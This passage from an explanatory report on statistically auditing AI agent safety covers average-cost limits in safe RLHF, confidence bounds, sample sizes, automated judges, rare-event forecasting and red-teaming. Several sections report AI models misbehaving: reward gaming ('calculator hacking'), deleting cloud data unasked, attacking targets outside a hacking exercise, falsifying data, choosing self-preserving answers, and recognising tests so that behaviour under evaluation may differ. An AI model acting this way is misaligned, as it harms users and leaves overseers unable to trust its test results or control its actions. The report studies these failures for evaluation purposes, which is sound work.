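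The penalty depends on whether costs are averaged before or after negative values are replaced with 0. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, average first, which would give a penalty of 0 on the two-prompt example. Their own costs lie between 0 and 1, so one very safe response cannot offset many harmful ones to the same extent. They state that their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" and argue that a limit on each response would make training brittle. Their theorem keeps the expected cost within a chosen tolerance of the limit if the penalty weight is large enough, and a smaller tolerance requires a larger weight. Their experiments use a moderate fixed weight, and they do not calculate the weight the theorem requires. An auditor should therefore read "certifiable" as describing an average limit, with a tolerance, under conditions that the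 released model may not meet.

The clearest evidence of safety compensation comes from an experiment by Peng and colleagues. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because the safe responses already offset the unsafe ones in the average and left no violation to correct. Training the same starting model with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

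They also compared finished models, all of which began as Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. SACPO is another method that works with an average limit.

| Training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

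The Safe RLHF model's average cost is far below a limit of 0, yet more than 9% of its responses exceed that limit. RePO did better on both measures of safety, and its responses also scored as more helpful. With the smaller Llama3.2-3B, the cost model rated 91.46% of RePO's responses as safe, compared with 76.74% of Safe RLHF's. But RePO also had a lower average cost for both models, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting safe responses offset unsafe ones.

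The two columns for safety disagree widely. Peng and colleagues trained and graded RePO with the same cost model, which may inflate its score. GPT-4 also judged mostly different prompts, so the gap reflects a change in both the judge and the test. Safe RLHF and SACPO also swap order between the columns. In Dai and colleagues' own evaluation, three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. An auditor who receives a figure such as "97% safe" needs to know who or what judged the responses.

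The cost model may be faulty. Pandit and colleagues point out that five responses to a prompt yield five safety labels but ten pairwise comparisons, and the comparisons can push the cost of the less safe of two harmless responses above 0. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. It scored a response about a fictional jailbreak as unsafe, although the response only advised calling a locksmith or waiting. Such errors shift the average for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

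These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024. Later studies found similar results, also with small models. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B under limits on the whole distribution of costs. The version that concentrated on the worst responses gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, even though its average cost was higher. An auditor who ranked the two models by average cost would have preferred the one with more unsafe responses. However, the safer model was less helpful than Safe RLHF, and another version gave safe responses only 88% of the time. Hounie and colleagues gave each training example its own limit and penalty weight, which reduced the largest violations.

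A limit that holds on average is still the usual choice. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the version from Safe RLHF as the standard objective.

### 95% confidence and 95% of episodes

A percentage in a safety claim may refer to something other than episodes. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, developed a training procedure with this guarantee:

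> P(the trained model's expected cost is within the limit) ≥ 1 − δ

If δ is 0.05, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. The probability concerns the data that the procedure happens to draw. The procedure sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate model on the rest, under a deliberately pessimistic limit. It then runs the candidate on the prompts it set aside and calculates an upper bound on the expected cost:

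> upper bound = sample average + t × (sample standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of test responses, and t is a factor from Student's t-distribution that depends on the confidence level. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. If the whole procedure is repeated many times, at most 5% of runs should return a model whose average breaks the limit. The guarantee does not specify the share of any model's responses that are safe.

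A model might score −10 on half of its responses and 5 on the other half, with a limit of 0 on the average. A test of 100 responses would typically give an average of about −2.5 and a standard deviation of about 7.5. With a t factor of 1.66, the upper bound on the average is about −1.25, so the model passes at 95% confidence even though the half of its responses that score 5 are harmful. A larger test would raise the confidence without changing the share of harmful responses.

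Conversely, an agent can break the average limit even if most of its episodes are harmless. An office agent that exposes 100 records in 5% of its episodes, and none in the rest, averages 5 records per episode, which is over the limit of 1.

| Claim | What the 95% counts | What may happen in the other 5% |
|---|---|---|
| "We are 95% confident that the average holds" | Repetitions of the training and testing procedure | The procedure returns a model with an average above the limit |
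| "95% of episodes are safe" | Episodes of one agent | An episode exceeds the stated cost, by any amount |

In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, at least 97% of the responses from models trained with the procedure scored as safe. Their theorem does not promise that rate, which they measured on particular models using their own cost model. They also tested the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times with δ set to 0.1, and no run returned an unsafe model. If the procedure failed 10% of the time, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about once in 24 attempts, so the result is fairly good evidence for the guarantee in that setting.

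The formula assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This is reasonable when the sample is large and the costs are moderate, but it can be badly wrong when harms are rare and large. Suppose an office agent exposes 10,000 records in one episode out of a thousand. It then exposes an average of 10 records per episode, ten times the limit. About 90% of the time, a test of 100 episodes will contain no leak, so the sample average, standard deviation and upper bound will all be 0 and the agent will pass, even though the test is meant to wrongly pass such an agent at most 5% of the time.

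Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that does not assume a normal distribution but requires a known maximum cost. With a maximum of 10,000 records and 100 episodes, it adds about 1,200 to the sample average. This agent would therefore fail certification, as it should, but so would an agent that never leaks, unless the test were far larger.

Both versions of the guarantee assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

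### What the average runs over

Once an auditor knows that a claim limits an expected value, they need to find out what varies in the calculation. There are at least five ways the office agent can leak ten records at a time and still average one record per episode.

| What varies | How an average of 1 record can arise |
|---|---|
| The agent's own chance | Any episode has a 10% probability of a ten-record leak |
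| Situations | The agent always leaks when someone asks for a customer list, which happens in 10% of episodes |
| Users | One customer in ten suffers a leak in every episode |
| Time | The agent leaks nothing for nine months and ten records per episode in the tenth |
| Policies during training | One saved version in ten leaks in every episode, and the others never do |

Tests often leave out the randomness in the agent's own responses. A language model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it can answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. When Dai and colleagues plotted the rewards and costs of their models, they generated the responses with greedy search, which always takes the most likely next word. Each prompt therefore had only one response, so the plot shows variation across prompts but not across repeated answers to the same prompt. If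 customers will use the model with random sampling, the auditor has to test it that way.

The average depends on how common each kind of situation is, and someone has to choose those proportions. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts in every round of training, combining prompts unrelated to safety with ones the model already handled well, ones it did not, and new attacks. When costs can be negative as well as positive, the mix can determine whether a model meets the limit. A model with a cost of 5 on every harmful prompt and −10 on every ordinary one has an average of at most 0 as long as no more than two thirds of the prompts are harmful. A developer could therefore bring a failing model within the limit by adding easy prompts to the test.

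The same problem arises without any retraining. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and choose among its responses by reward minus a penalty for harmfulness. They set the size of the penalty on a small set of prompts so that expected harmfulness meets the limit, and caution that it may be wrong if users send different prompts. Their result about expected harmfulness applies when the system chooses between complete responses, but the penalty is only a rule of thumb when the system steers the model word by word.

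An average over users can hide the fact that some of them bear all the harm. Hounie and colleagues raise this objection to average limits, since a model may do worst on the kinds of input that were rare in its training data. A simple check is to break the average down by user, department or language, though some groups may have too few episodes to judge.

An average over time or over training can also hide periods when the agent broke the limit, because safer periods offset them. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2024) defines "constraint violation" as the total gap between the limit and the results of all the policies used in training, so a policy on the safe side of the limit reduces the total. If the office agent averaged 2 records per episode in the first half of training and 0 in the second, its total violation would be zero,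 even though every policy in the first half broke the limit. "Zero constraint violation" in a research paper may therefore mean that safe and unsafe periods cancelled out.

The safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues applies to each policy separately, which rules out this kind of cancelling. But each policy's expected cost still averages over the car's starting positions and random disturbances to its movement. An auditor could write the claim as "for every policy used in training, on average over starting positions and disturbances, with high probability over what the method learns".

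The office agent averages 1 record in all five cases in the table, so an auditor can tell them apart only by looking at how the number of records varies.

### Rerunning the bad episodes

The *law of total variance* separates variation within a situation from variation between situations. Let S stand for everything that is settled before the agent acts, such as the instruction, the customer and the contents of the mailbox. Then:

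> Var(cost) = E[Var(cost | S)] + Var(E[cost | S])

The first term on the right measures how much the cost varies when the same situation repeats. The second measures how much the average cost differs between situations.

Two hypothetical agents each leak ten records in 10% of episodes. The *coin agent* has a 10% chance of leaking in every situation. The *trigger agent* always leaks in a certain tenth of situations and never in the others.

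| Agent | Variance within situations | Variance between situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Trigger | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The agents have the same average, the same total variance and the same share of over-limit episodes. In a test of 1,000 episodes, each would go over the limit in about 100. Reading those transcripts may suggest a pattern, but rerunning the same situations tests for one directly. If each agent went over the limit in exactly 100 episodes and the auditor reran those situations, the trigger agent would go over again in all 100, while the coin agent would do so in about 10, since its chance is 10% in every situation.

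Chance alone is unlikely to hide this difference, because the coin agent's result will usually be between 4 and 16. The auditor should count only the reruns, because the original episodes were selected for being bad and would make any agent look consistent.

Most real agents will fall somewhere between the two. If p is the share of over-limit episodes in the first test and r is the share of reruns that go over the limit again, then:

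> share of the variance due to situations = (r − p) / (1 − p)

If 40 of the 100 reruns exceed the limit, differences in risk between situations account for (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9, or one third, of the variance in whether an episode exceeds it. The rest is due to chance.

The auditor has to recreate the situation while letting the agent make new random choices. Software usually generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed, and a rerun with the same seed will repeat every choice. The coin agent would then leak in all 100 reruns and look like the trigger agent. Replies from the outside world are harder to handle. If a colleague's answer led to the leak and the colleague answers differently in the rerun, the agent may behave well because of the new answer rather than its own random choices. Replaying recorded replies helps, but the agent may ask a new question for which no reply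 was recorded.

An agent that leaks in every tenth episode, whatever the request, will also go over the limit in about 10 of the reruns. The test will not distinguish it from the coin agent, even though it makes no random choices. Running the episodes in a different order will reveal the pattern, because the leaks will stay at the same positions in the sequence while the requests move. If the developer supplies different versions of the agent to different customers, the auditor has to repeat the test on several versions, since rerunning one shows nothing about the others.

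A buyer can use the result to judge how far the certified average will apply to its own work. If the situations that set off the trigger agent make up 30% of a department's requests instead of 10%, that agent's average rises from 1 record to 3, while the coin agent's average stays at 1 whatever the department asks it to do.

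## Deciding how many episodes to examine and what to report

An auditor needs far fewer transcripts to find one leak than to measure the average, and both numbers rise steeply as leaks become rarer. The simplest calculations assume that the auditor draws episodes independently and at random from the reference distribution.

### Finding a leak and measuring the average

If a share p of an agent's episodes go over the limit, the chance that n transcripts include at least one of them is:

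> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To measure the average, the auditor chooses a margin of error and a confidence level. For an estimate that falls within the margin 95% of the time, the usual formula is:

> n ≈ (1.96 × standard deviation of cost / margin)²

| Agent | Transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing an over-limit episode | Standard deviation of cost | Transcripts to estimate the average to within 0.5 records |
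|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten | 29 | 3 | 139 |
| One-in-a-thousand | 2,995 | 31.6 | about 15,400 |

The last figure is rough, because the formula treats the sample average as normally distributed. A sample of 15,400 episodes contains only about 15 leaks, so few that the distribution is lopsided. An exact calculation shows that the estimate falls within the margin about 96% of the time, so the figure is good enough for planning.

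In practice, the auditor has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few leaks, so a sample with unusually few of them will look more precise than it is.

### Two ways for an audit to go wrong

Suppose an auditor reads 100 transcripts and passes the agent if the sample average is at most 1 record. This audit can fail an agent that complies with the limit or pass one that doesn't.

| Agent's leaks | True average | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
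|---|---|---|---|
| 10 records in 10% of episodes | 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 10 records in 20% of episodes | 2 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 records in 0.1% of episodes | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 records in 0.2% of episodes | 2 | 82% | 18% |

When each leak exposes ten records, the audit almost always catches an agent at twice the limit. It also fails the compliant agent, which leaks in one episode in ten, 42% of the time. That agent's average is exactly at the limit, so many samples average above it by chance.

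When leaks expose a thousand records each, the audit is close to useless. The verdict depends only on whether the 100 transcripts include a leak, and they usually don't, even if the agent exposes twice as many records as the limit allows.

With a stricter pass mark, fewer noncompliant agents pass but more compliant ones fail, while a larger sample can reduce both errors. Whoever sets the pass mark has to decide which error matters more. If developers must prove that their agents comply, the auditor should calculate the highest average consistent with the sample and pass the agent only if that figure is within the limit. If the auditor must prove a breach, it should fail the agent only if the lowest average consistent with the sample exceeds the limit. Many samples will prove neither compliance nor a breach, and the auditor should then report the result as "inconclusive".

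### What a clean sample rules out

*Exact binomial bounds* give the range of leak rates consistent with a sample. The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which only 5% of samples of that size would contain as few leaks as were observed. If all n transcripts are clean, the bound p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, an approximation known as the *rule of three*.

After 300 clean transcripts, the leak rate may still be 1%. One leak in 300 transcripts raises the upper bound on that rate to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

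If the lower bound on an agent's true average is below the limit, a sample average above the limit does not establish a failure. Suppose an auditor finds one leak of 1,000 records in 100 transcripts. The sample average is 10 records per transcript, ten times the limit of 1. But the true leak rate could be as low as 0.05% or as high as 4.7%, so if every leak exposes 1,000 records, the true average could be anywhere from 0.5 to 47. The sample is inconclusive because this range includes the limit.

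A bound on the leak rate limits the average number of records exposed per episode only if the size of each leak is also bounded. If no episode can expose more than M records, the average is at most M times the leak rate.

| Largest possible leak | Highest average after 300 clean transcripts | Clean transcripts needed to show an average of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 records | 0.5 | 149 |
| 1,000 records | 10 | 2,995 |
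| 10,000 records | 100 | about 30,000 |
| No maximum | No bound | No number is enough |

The maximum leak has to come from outside the sample, for example from a database that limits the agent to 50 records per episode. The largest leak in the sample can't serve as the maximum, because a clean sample contains no leaks.

The one-in-a-thousand agent complies with its limit, but it would pass this test, by producing 2,995 clean transcripts in a row, only 5% of the time. To pass reliably, a developer needs a much safer agent. For example, one that exposed 1,000 records in one episode out of 100,000 would pass about 97% of the time.

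### Repeated attempts and related episodes

These bounds assume that the auditor fixed the number of transcripts beforehand and accepted whatever the result was. If an agent leaks in 1% of its episodes, a batch of 300 transcripts will be clean only about 5% of the time. But a developer who runs ten batches will get at least one clean batch about 40% of the time, and could submit only that one. An auditor who keeps checking the results and stops at the first good one also violates the assumption.

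One remedy is to plan the number of checks and divide the 5% allowance among them. With five checks, each gets 1%, and ruling out a leak rate of 1% takes 459 clean transcripts instead of 299. The auditor should also ask for every batch the developer ran, including those with leaks.

Related episodes are a less obvious problem. Suppose 300 transcripts come from 30 customers, with ten transcripts each. If a leak depends partly on how a customer's files are set up, the second transcript from a customer adds less information than the first. With m transcripts per customer and a correlation of ρ between episodes from the same customer, a standard approximation is:

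> effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 300 transcripts give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and a sample with no leaks can't rule out a leak rate of about 5%. If ρ is 1, meaning each customer has leaks in every episode or in none, they give only as much information as 30, and the leak rate could be nearly 10%. An auditor can't estimate ρ from a sample with no leaks, so the safest plan is to take one transcript from each of 300 customers.

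### Sampling where leaks are likely

An auditor who suspects a particular kind of request can study it directly. Suppose requests to export a customer list make up 0.1% of the reference distribution. A random sample of 1,000 would include about one of them. In a *stratified sample*, the auditor might draw 300 export requests and 700 others, and weight the two groups by their real shares:

> estimated average = 0.001 × (average for exports) + 0.999 × (average for other requests)

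If the agent exposes 1,000 records on every export request and none otherwise, the weighted estimate is exactly 1 record per episode, and it requires 1,000 transcripts instead of 15,400. Without the weights, the same sample would give an average of 300 records per episode.

The method works less well for dangers that the auditor hasn't thought of. Even with 700 clean transcripts, the leak rate on other requests could still be as high as 0.43%. If those leaks could also expose 1,000 records each, they could raise the average by as much as 4.3 records.

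*Importance sampling* is a more general version. The auditor draws episodes from a distribution in which leaks are common, then multiplies each episode's cost by the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the test. If export requests make up half of the test episodes but 0.1% of real ones, the auditor multiplies the cost of each leak in those episodes by 0.002.

The same correction works for the agent's own random choices. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to steer a language model towards harmful responses and use importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would produce them. But if the steered model never produces some kind of harm that the original model does, the estimate will be too low, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the data.

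*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If one response in ten reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second, and one in ten of those reaches a third, the probability of reaching the third level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. At each level, the auditor estimates a probability near 0.1, which takes far fewer samples than estimating 0.001 directly.

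*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts this technique from particle simulation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) sets the probability at each level to 0.1 and compares the resulting estimates with those from plain random sampling. It measures overlong and repetitive output, which both come in degrees. If an agent exposes either no records or 1,000, there are no intermediate levels unless the auditor can find warning signs that come before a leak, such as a skipped check.

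### Errors by the automated judge

Few auditors can read 15,400 transcripts, so another language model often does the first reading. Suppose this judge catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes. In 10,000 transcripts, the results would typically be:

| Agent | Leaks flagged | Clean episodes flagged | Share of flags that are real leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 91% |
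| One-in-a-thousand | 9 of 10 | 100 of 9,990 | 8% |

For the one-in-a-thousand agent, the flags suggest a leak rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

> true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For rare harms, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the auditor believed the rate was 1.05% when it was really 1%, the corrected leak rate would fall by more than half. Having a person check every flag is safer.

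Checking flagged transcripts doesn't reveal the leaks the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of leaks, 300 transcripts without a flag are consistent with a leak rate of up to 2%, rather than 1%. The auditor can measure the detection rate by planting known leaks among the transcripts, although planted leaks may be easier to spot than real ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example with very low rates of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automated monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) at severity 3 or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's.

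Astra's true rate of such flags is probably between 0.04% and 0.09%, by the exact binomial method. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the level for misbehaviour as part of a broader plan, so the rate of severity-4 flags is at most about 1 in 18,000 by the rule of three.

However, these bounds apply to flags, not to misbehaviour. OpenAI adds that the monitor has given severity 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. There are therefore no genuine cases from which to estimate how often it misses one.

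### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A deployed agent can handle so many requests that even careful sampling misses behaviour that is certain to occur. An agent that leaks once in a million requests would leak about 1,000 times in a billion, but a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find no leaks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such behaviour.

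The method starts from the *elicitation probability* of a request, the chance that the model will misbehave when it receives that request. A single response only shows whether the model misbehaved that time. The probability can be estimated by repeating the request or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of causing a leak, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100 (10⁻²) chance. The exponent has halved. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1 in 3 chance.

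In practice, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

> log(share of requests that score higher) = a × score + b

Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest request in a larger deployment. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

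The paper's main experiments used 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely four Claude models were to give particular harmful answers. The paper compares its forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. It averages the forecast errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these averages into factors.

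| What they forecast | Typical error of the straight-line method | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests above a set elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from a test of 1,000 requests | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The 50-fold error partly reflects a few very bad forecasts. When tests of 100 to 1,000 requests were used to predict deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the straight-line method came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates, and the straight-line method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

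Jones and colleagues also forecast how often system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model, would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the share of such prompts were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. They caution that these answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended work.

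The third forecast in the table is the most relevant to an office agent. If every request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak, no single request looks dangerous, but at least one leak in 10,000 requests is almost certain.

The forecasts' two main assumptions are that the test requests come from the same distribution as the deployment requests and that the straight line continues far beyond the tested range. The largest deployments in the experiments had 500,000 requests, built partly by reusing the original 100,000, whereas real deployments can reach billions.

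*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines the second assumption and lists several common distributions for which the line bends, including the normal distribution. It also points out that the forecast may be far too low if the deployment contains a kind of task that was too rare to appear in the test. The one-in-a-thousand agent could fail this way if it leaks only on export requests. A test of 100 requests will probably include no export requests, and the other requests would not reveal the leak.

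### Testing forecasts against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates after release. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response, and had a new model write a replacement. They used the share of bad replacements to predict how often the new model would misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and graded 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

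Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. However, it was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, partly because many rates had barely changed.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", a way for the model to earn credit without doing the task as intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An audit therefore needs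 realistic tools and surroundings as well as a representative set of requests.

Small changes to the instructions can matter as much. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. Both figures could be accurate for the instructions used, but a company that relied on the second while giving vaguer instructions could badly underestimate how often the agent would attack outside targets.

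### When the agent can tell that it is in a test

If an agent behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, even a random sample of test episodes won't show how it behaves outside tests. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness* and usually measure it by looking for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

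The outside evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 41% to 51% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, depending on how much the model reasoned. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The exact binomial method would give a narrow confidence interval around 0.17%, but Apollo concluded that low rates like this are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

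Newer models appear to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

An auditor can allow for the worst case by discarding every transcript in which the agent recognised the test. If the agent did so in 41% of 300 clean transcripts, 177 remain, and the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 1% to 1.7%. This correction is too small if the agent sometimes recognises a test without writing that down. It may also be unnecessary, since an agent can notice a test and behave as it normally would. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model mentioned evaluation, Astra had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

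Replaying real work makes tests harder to recognise. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, 9.6% of Astra's runs showed evaluation awareness, a far smaller share than in Apollo's tests. But the rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. An auditor should measure evaluation awareness in both the test and ordinary use, and treat a large difference as a sign that the test may not represent deployment.

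### What the report should contain

An audit report should state the rate of over-limit episodes, their severity, the worst case, how consistently the agent behaves, and the reference distribution. After reading 3,000 transcripts from each agent in the running example, an auditor would typically be able to report:

| | Steady | One-in-ten | One-in-a-thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-limit episodes | 0 | 300 | 3 |
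| 95% upper bound on their rate | 0.1% | 11% | 0.26% |
| Average records exposed in those episodes | – | 10 | 1,000 |
| Most records exposed in any episode | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average over all episodes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows distinguish the agents, but the last doesn't. The upper bound also shows how uncertain the average is. If a leak can't exceed 1,000 records, the agent that leaks in one episode in a thousand could still average as many as about 2.6 records per episode, so 3,000 transcripts do not prove that it complies. For the worst case, the report should give both the largest leak in the sample and the largest that the agent's access would allow.

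The rate and the severity need separate figures because multiplying them gives the average again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured 15 models on twelve metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because safety violations are "inherently a *tail phenomenon*", and averaging can hide an agent that causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time.

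Their separate safety score is still an average:

> safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Suppose a judge rated a leak of one record as low, ten as medium and 1,000 as high. The steady agent would then score 0.75, the one-in-ten agent 0.95 and the one-in-a-thousand agent 0.999. The agent with the largest leaks would have an almost perfect score, because a leak of 1,000 records counts as only four times as bad as a leak of one.

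Rabanser and colleagues also publish the two parts of the score, which are more informative than the score alone. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents their current results, one agent has a safety score of 0.97. It broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, and these violations had an average severity of 0.53, slightly worse than medium.

The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. In simulated customer service, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common problem. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly.

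The number of tasks limits what these safety results can show. The customer-service test has 26 tasks, and each model attempted each task five times. If the outcome depends mainly on the task, the 130 episodes provide little more information than 26 would. In that case, a model that committed no serious violations in the test could still commit one in about 11% of similar tasks.

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues repeat each task and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if every attempt has the same result and 0 if half succeed. Averages for the 15 agents on the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87. An auditor can apply the formula to leaks instead of successes. The coin agent, which leaks at random, scores 0.64, while the trigger agent, which always leaks in the same situations, scores 1, so high consistency doesn't mean that an agent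 is safe. Rare leaks also hardly affect the score. An agent with a 0.1% chance of leaking on each attempt scores 0.996.

Two runs can also reach the same result differently. In one run the office agent might check the recipient, and in another it might skip the check and happen to get the address right. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) compare the sequences of actions an agent takes when given the original instruction and reworded versions of it. They find that these comparisons reveal far more about an agent's weaknesses than its success rate does. For an auditor, a check that the agent makes in only some runs is a warning even if no transcript contains a leak.

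The entry for the reference distribution should state where the requests came from, which period they cover, what the auditor left out, and which version of the agent ran, with which tools, instructions and settings. Exclusions that seem minor can determine whether the results apply. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out ChatGPT Enterprise traffic and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments. Their rates are therefore weak evidence about an agent that handles a company's correspondence, where much of the risk comes from sending the wrong file.

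## What red-teaming a single transcript can and cannot show

*Red-teaming* is a search for failures. A red-teamer guesses where an agent might go wrong, builds situations to test the guess, and uses each result to plan the next attempt. A transcript of a failure proves that the agent can fail in that way. But because the red-teamer chose the situation, the transcript is weak evidence of how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

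### Searching and sampling

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) compared it with deliberate search on agents that drove simulated cars or controlled simulated humanoid bodies. Reliably finding even one failure by random testing could take more resources than training the agent. The deliberate search used a second program, trained to predict from the starting conditions how likely the agent was to fail. This search needed 198 times fewer samples than random testing in one domain and 3,100 times fewer in the other.

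The failure rate during such a search doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. If a red-teamer gets the office agent to leak in 30 of 50 attempts, the 60% depends on the red-teamer's skill and choice of requests as well as on the agent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) contrasts adversarial testing, which adapts its prompts to find the worst failures, with a method that fixes the prompts beforehand and repeats them. Only the fixed-prompt method gives failure frequencies with a clear statistical meaning.

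Comparing two agents by how often red-teamers succeed against them is also risky. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from "attack success rates" rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements of low validity. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give examples of both problems. In one test, an attack method led another by 32 percentage points, but after the researchers changed how many answers each method could collect and how it searched, the first method trailed by 50 points. Another group of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing.

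A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. If 300 randomly sampled transcripts are all clean, that gives an upper bound of about 1% on the leak rate. 300 failed red-team attempts give no such bound, because the red-teamer didn't draw them at random. The failed attempts may still be better evidence than the random transcripts if the red-teamer was skilled and knew the system well. An audit report should therefore describe who searched, for how long, and with what access.

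### What one over-limit transcript refutes

Suppose an auditor has a transcript in which the office agent exposed ten records. The transcript's value as evidence depends on how the auditor obtained it.

| Claim | A red-teamer found the leak | The leak was one of ten episodes drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| No episode exposes more than 1 record | False, if the claim covers the situation | False |
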